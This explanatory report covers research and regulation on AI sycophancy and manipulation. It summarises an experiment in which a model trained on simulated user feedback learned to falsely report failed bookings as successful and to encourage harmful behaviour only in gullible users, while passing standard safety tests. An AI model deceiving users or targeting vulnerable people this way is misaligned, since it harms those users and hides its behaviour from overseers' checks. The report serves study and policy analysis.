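That pattern doesn't establish that chatbots make people lonely. Someone with nobody to talk to in the evening may spend longer with a chatbot, so heavy users would be lonelier on average even if the chatbot had no effect or made each of them slightly less lonely. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but it doesn't account for events during the study, such as a break-up, that could increase both loneliness and use. Random assignment supports conclusions about voice and text, but not about the amount of use, which wasn't assigned. And because everyone had a chatbot, the experiment can't show how having one differs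 from having none.

OpenAI's companion study, by Jason Phang and others, examined emotional use among ordinary ChatGPT users. These users behaved more naturally, but people who turn to ChatGPT for comfort differ from those who use it for spreadsheets, so it is even harder to separate cause from effect.

A better test would ask a randomly chosen half of a group of regular users to cut down. Suppose they then used the chatbot for 20 minutes less a day than the other half, and their loneliness fell by 0.1 points more. If the request affected loneliness only by reducing use, an hour less use a day would reduce loneliness by about 0.3 points. The result would matter for the rules on companion chatbots, described in the next section.

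Users' ratings may not reveal harm. The Decoder reports that Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude and found that some users had become emotionally dependent on it or treated it as an authority. These users at first rated some of the harmful conversations positively. Anthropic concluded that making models less sycophantic wouldn't be enough, because the risk comes from how the user and model interact.

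### Treating users differently

A model trained on approval could simply flatter everyone, as the withdrawn version of GPT-4o seemed to do. But people differ in what they approve of, and a model that can tell them apart can earn more approval by treating them differently. For a given message from a user, the quantity that training rewards is

expected approval = Σ P(type of user | message) × P(approval | type of user, reply),

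summed over the types of user who might have written the message. The first factor is inference, and the second is a prediction of how people will react. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the reply is true or good for the user.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether they should bet their savings on a football match. Most want sensible advice, but 20 of them want encouragement. The chance that each group approves of a reply is as follows:

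| Users | Approve if the chatbot encourages the bet | Approve if it advises against it |
|---|---|---|
| 980 who want sensible advice | 10% | 70% |
| 20 who want encouragement | 90% | 30% |

The expected number of approvals is 116 if a chatbot encourages everybody to take the bet and 692 if it advises everybody against it. A chatbot that can't distinguish the groups therefore gets the most approvals by giving everybody good advice. One that can distinguish them gets more, an expected 704, by encouraging the 20 and advising the rest against the bet.

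The model doesn't need to be certain that a user wants encouragement. With these figures, giving it earns more reward on average once the chance that the user wants it passes 50%. Only one user in 50 wants it, so the odds start at 1 to 49. Two independent clues, each slightly more than seven times as common among these 20 people as among the others, are enough to raise the chance above 50%. A long message can easily contain two clues, and an earlier section described how much models can infer from text about a writer's mood and circumstances. Better inference would therefore make a model trained this way more dangerous to the few people who reward bad advice.

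The developer would have trouble noticing, because average approval rises from 69.2% to 70.4%, which looks like a small improvement, and 98% of users still get good advice.

### Targeted manipulation of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this behaviour in an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had almost always behaved well in the chosen situations before the experiment. The model talked with users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to produce more of the kinds of reply that were approved, and repeated the cycle.

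Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to win users' approval. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it for themselves, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and approved if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them, sometimes with practical advice.

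The researchers then made only some of the therapy users reward such replies. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, while the others' descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to treat the two groups differently when their descriptions differed in other ways.

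Ordinary safety tests missed the change. On standard measures of sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as it had before training. Two remedies also disappointed:

- Mixing in examples of safe behaviour had little effect on the harm, even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's test scores, so it could make a harmful model look safer.
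- Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not always. In the booking task, it stopped the lies about successful bookings, and the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. For example, it might ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They call this "motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who find arguments for what they already want to do. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the written reasoning is poor evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

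#### Limits of the simulation

All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers decided what they would reward. The experiment can therefore show what a model may learn if some people reward bad advice, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is plausible and, given their result for 2%, enough to affect what a model learns. They acknowledge that one of their settings, in which users enjoyed a harmful action and then rated the chatbot more highly, was unrealistic.

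Every therapy conversation in the simulated training data involved a temptation of this kind, whereas a real chatbot learns mostly from requests about code, recipes and homework. With far fewer examples and noisier ratings from real people, a model might never find the pattern. However, a large company collects vastly more ratings than these experiments used, and its models are better at picking up clues. The largest model that Williams and colleagues tested, with 27 billion parameters, also behaved worse after training.

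They cite related experiments with real people by Wen and others (2024), in which training on human ratings taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit individually than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will rate its answer, while a user's message contains many clues about the user who will rate it. The model can learn tricks that work on evaluators in general, but it can't choose a different trick for each one.

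The withdrawal of GPT-4o showed that training partly on real users' ratings can coincide with a sharp rise in flattery, but it doesn't fill the gap in the evidence. OpenAI found the problem within days because the flattery was so widespread. A model that misbehaved with one user in 50 would attract far fewer complaints, and the affected users would be giving it good ratings.

### When the system changes the person who judges it

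In the cases described so far, users' preferences stay fixed and the model learns to exploit them. Training a model on approval can also lead it to change the preferences people use to judge it, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues described.

Suppose a man has missed his sister's wedding. Before talking to a chatbot, he would rate advice to apologise 6 out of 7 and reassurance that he did nothing wrong 3 out of 7. After a long, flattering conversation, he would rate the apology advice 2 and the reassurance 6. The chatbot's developer sees only the later ratings and will conclude that he wanted flattery. His earlier ratings aren't necessarily a better guide, since he might have started out blaming himself for something that wasn't his fault.

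The experiments by Cheng and colleagues may contain a mild version of this. Participants rated the AI after it had told them they were right, so its influence may explain some of their preference for the flattering version. People might answer differently if asked beforehand which kind of adviser they would want.

After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help reduce flattery that people enjoy briefly and later regret. But it could strengthen the incentive to change people, as planning over more steps did in Carroll's example of Bob. A chatbot rewarded for satisfaction over a year could earn more reward by making its users easier to please or more dependent on it.

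No experiment has yet established how serious this is. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training rather than a lack of incentive to manipulate, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve.

Developers could instead ask outsiders, whom the chatbot hasn't influenced, to judge the advice. Cheng and colleagues did something similar when they used the forum's verdicts as their standard. But outsiders hear only one side of the story and apply their own values, and the researchers acknowledge that the values of the forum's users probably reflect prevailing American norms.

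## What developers and laws restrict, and the dispute over where the limit belongs

Rules against harmful influence can limit what a system infers about people's feelings and beliefs, how persuasive a model may become, or what people do with it, such as tricking a customer into a purchase.

Limits on what AI systems may infer about people make most sense where one side has power over the other. If software wrongly labels an employee as angry, the employee may have no way to contest it. But a chatbot needs some idea of a user's state of mind to comfort or advise them well. Such limits would also do little about political persuasion, because models can change people's minds with almost no information about them.

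One argument for limiting the capability itself is that a developer can test it before release. Afterwards, the developer has to catch each misuse separately, and can't do so at all if people run the model on their own computers. However, models are persuasive in large part because they know many facts and can explain them. The same ability weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and a model that couldn't argue well would probably be a worse teacher.

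Rules on how AI is used don't restrict honest argument, but enforcing them requires someone to detect and prove misuse. The rules also need a definition of deception that settles whether a misleading selection of true facts counts.

### The EU's bans on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is intended to distort people's behaviour or has that effect, and if it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, subject to the same test of harm.

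The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give examples of how the two bans apply. A system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy manipulates them. One that sells insurance to older people by exploiting their reduced mental capacity may break the second ban. But a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is outside both bans, because the benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. A companion chatbot designed to be more engaging is also outside both, unless it is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

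According to the guidelines, lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and lets people judge for themselves. The chatbot that covertly argued with its users for eight weeks does not fit that description. The ban would probably still not cover it, since it barely changed their opinions and caused no obvious harm.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. Suppose a chatbot manipulates a million customers into wasting €5 each. A court that considered each customer separately would find no significant harm, although together they lost €5 million. EU consumer law could still apply, because it doesn't require the harm to be significant.

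The paper also distinguishes between harm caused by the process of manipulation and harm caused by its outcome. It argues that undermining someone's ability to reason wrongs them even if they ignore the attempt. The Act bans manipulation only when a harmful outcome is at least likely, so the two differ on what kind of harm counts as well as how large it must be.

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

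Article 5 also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets this ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of walking. The ban's wording doesn't include that condition, but the Commission adds it to match the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system.

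The ban therefore covers inference from typing rhythm but not from text alone. An employer could search staff messages for signs of anger without breaking this rule, but couldn't infer anger from how staff type. The guidelines give a milder example of text analysis, software that judges the tone of an article. But the law firm CMS lists inference from written text in general as outside the ban, along with call centres that track customers' emotions from their voices.

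The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a practice outside Article 5 may still break other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation. The guidelines also aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban more broadly than they do.

The exception for text is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. The Act gives the limited reliability of emotion recognition as a reason for concern, and the guidelines cite Barrett's review of the evidence on faces. But models and human readers also missed many of the emotions that writers reported in their own posts. An employer also has no less power over staff when it reads their messages instead of their faces. A better reason may be that people have more control over what they write than over their expression or heartbeat.

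### Chatbot companions in China and campaign texts in the United States

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, five Chinese government bodies published rules on human-like interaction services in April 2026. The rules came into force on 15 July. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that they cover "emotional interaction services" and make providers liable if they don't comply. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the rules respond to concerns about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, especially among minors and older adults.

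Article 19 of the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert. An easy exit helps people who want to stop, but not those who have become attached and want to continue. Article 13 requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and respond. Providers will often have to infer something about a user's state of mind to notice that the user is in danger, so a duty to protect users can require the kind of inference that other rules try to limit.

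The US regulates campaign chatbots much less. CBS News reports that most states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with AI. A demonstration chatbot it tested opened with "Hi! I'm an Agent from the Trump 2024 team". Someone who works with AI might recognise "agent" as a term for software, but many voters would think it meant a person. When the reporter asked whether it was a campaign worker, the chatbot described itself as a "digital assistant". A disclosure rule would need to specify the wording campaigns must use.

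### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, according to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

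*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 update, keeps manipulation as a category and classes it as a misuse risk. That classification fits a campaign or fraudster using a model better than it fits a model that learns to flatter users because they reward flattery.

DeepMind published its first test results in the 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the document that accompanied the model's release, and a related safety report. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* gives the full experiment, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

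- The first group talked to a version of Gemini with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- The second talked to a version with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, which was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- The third read cards that argued selectively for one option.

Another language model then checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Without a comparable figure for human campaigners, it is hard to say whether 8.8% is high.

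Using more of these tactics did not reliably make the chatbot more effective. On public policy, both versions changed more opinions than the cards did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. The instruction to manipulate did help to strengthen people's views about the investments and to reverse their preferences between supplements. The version without that instruction was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference between supplements. The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics made it repetitive, and that the cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from other users.

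Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change of opinion, and attacks on outsiders correlated with more. A model may use guilt when a listener is already resisting, so the correlation doesn't show that guilt is ineffective.

If the policy result holds more widely, a ban on manipulative tactics would put honest campaigners at little disadvantage, but for the same reason it would do little to reduce AI's influence on political opinion. The experiment also gives limited evidence about when a model becomes dangerous. Its "efficacy" score counts any change of mind, whether manipulation or a good argument caused it. For ethical reasons, participants could not suffer real harm and could give up at most a small bonus. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the capability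 level as "exploratory" and cautions that behaviour in the experiment may not predict behaviour outside it.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the second version of its Preparedness Framework (its equivalent of DeepMind's rules), published on 15 April 2025. The first version had tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion.

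OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost, or no actor of that kind could have, with the tools of about 2021.
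5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI states that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, without specifying which ones it fails. Persuasion may meet the fourth, which counts a large fall in cost as new. The second is harder to meet, because the large effects found in experiments have not yet visibly affected an election. The third may be the deciding criterion, because a manipulated election could do great damage to a democracy without killing anyone or destroying wealth, and so without counting as severe. The exclusion therefore follows largely from how OpenAI defines severe harm, and is poor evidence that persuasion is safe.

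OpenAI's other reason is that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It supports technical standards and state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's announcement of the change, lists its own measures for handling persuasion: its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; limits on political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of misuse.

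These measures depend heavily on catching people who break the rules. When researchers had GPT-4.1 and three other chatbots argue for a policy, none refused. These requests were for research, but a model can't easily distinguish them from requests made for a campaign.

Fortune (2025) reports that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks. OpenAI promises to publish test results for every tracked category with each major release, so it no longer has to include persuasion in its system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

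Persuasion remains in the framework only as part of other risks. For example, OpenAI is studying whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack by itself, including by tricking people when necessary.

Ten days after publishing the new version, OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A persuasion test might not have caught the sycophancy, because the model was agreeing with people rather than persuading them to change their minds.

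*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its model Astra had come close to a critical threshold for cybersecurity, not persuasion. It isn't clear whether a new version has replaced the second one. OpenAI also revised its Model Spec in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new version includes helping users make their own decisions, but the company acknowledged that current models don't yet fully follow it.

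### Evidence on four safeguards

In the experiments described earlier, disclosing an AI speaker's aim weakened its influence, while labelling it as AI or giving a general warning of bias did little. A useful label would therefore show what the chatbot is meant to persuade people of and who is paying for it. Covert operators will ignore a rule requiring such labels, and when a model has picked up a slant in training, there is no stated purpose to disclose.

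A label has some value even if it doesn't change how persuasive the software is. If people know that they are talking to a campaign's software and know who can read the conversation, they may decide not to tell it about their family.

Accuracy requirements would protect people from false beliefs, but not necessarily from persuasion, since models don't seem to need false claims to persuade. A model told to include many facts may also struggle to meet these requirements. Vector Political, the firm that texted millions of voters, already uses a second AI to check each answer for errors before sending it. This can catch an invented statistic but would let through a one-sided selection of true ones.

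Limits on message length have better experimental support, because the AI lost its lead over trained debaters when it had to write less and at a slower pace. A length limit alone might not be enough, because a chatbot could split a long reply into several quick messages. People may also learn less from short replies, which could be acceptable in a campaign text but not when someone asks a chatbot to explain a mortgage.

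The EU restricts the use of personal data in online political advertising, although access to such data makes little difference to how persuasive a single political conversation is. Advertisers may target people only with data those people have provided, and only with their explicit consent. They may not profile people using especially sensitive data, such as religion or health. These rules may mainly affect whom advertisers contact, and they can't stop a model from learning about people during a conversation.
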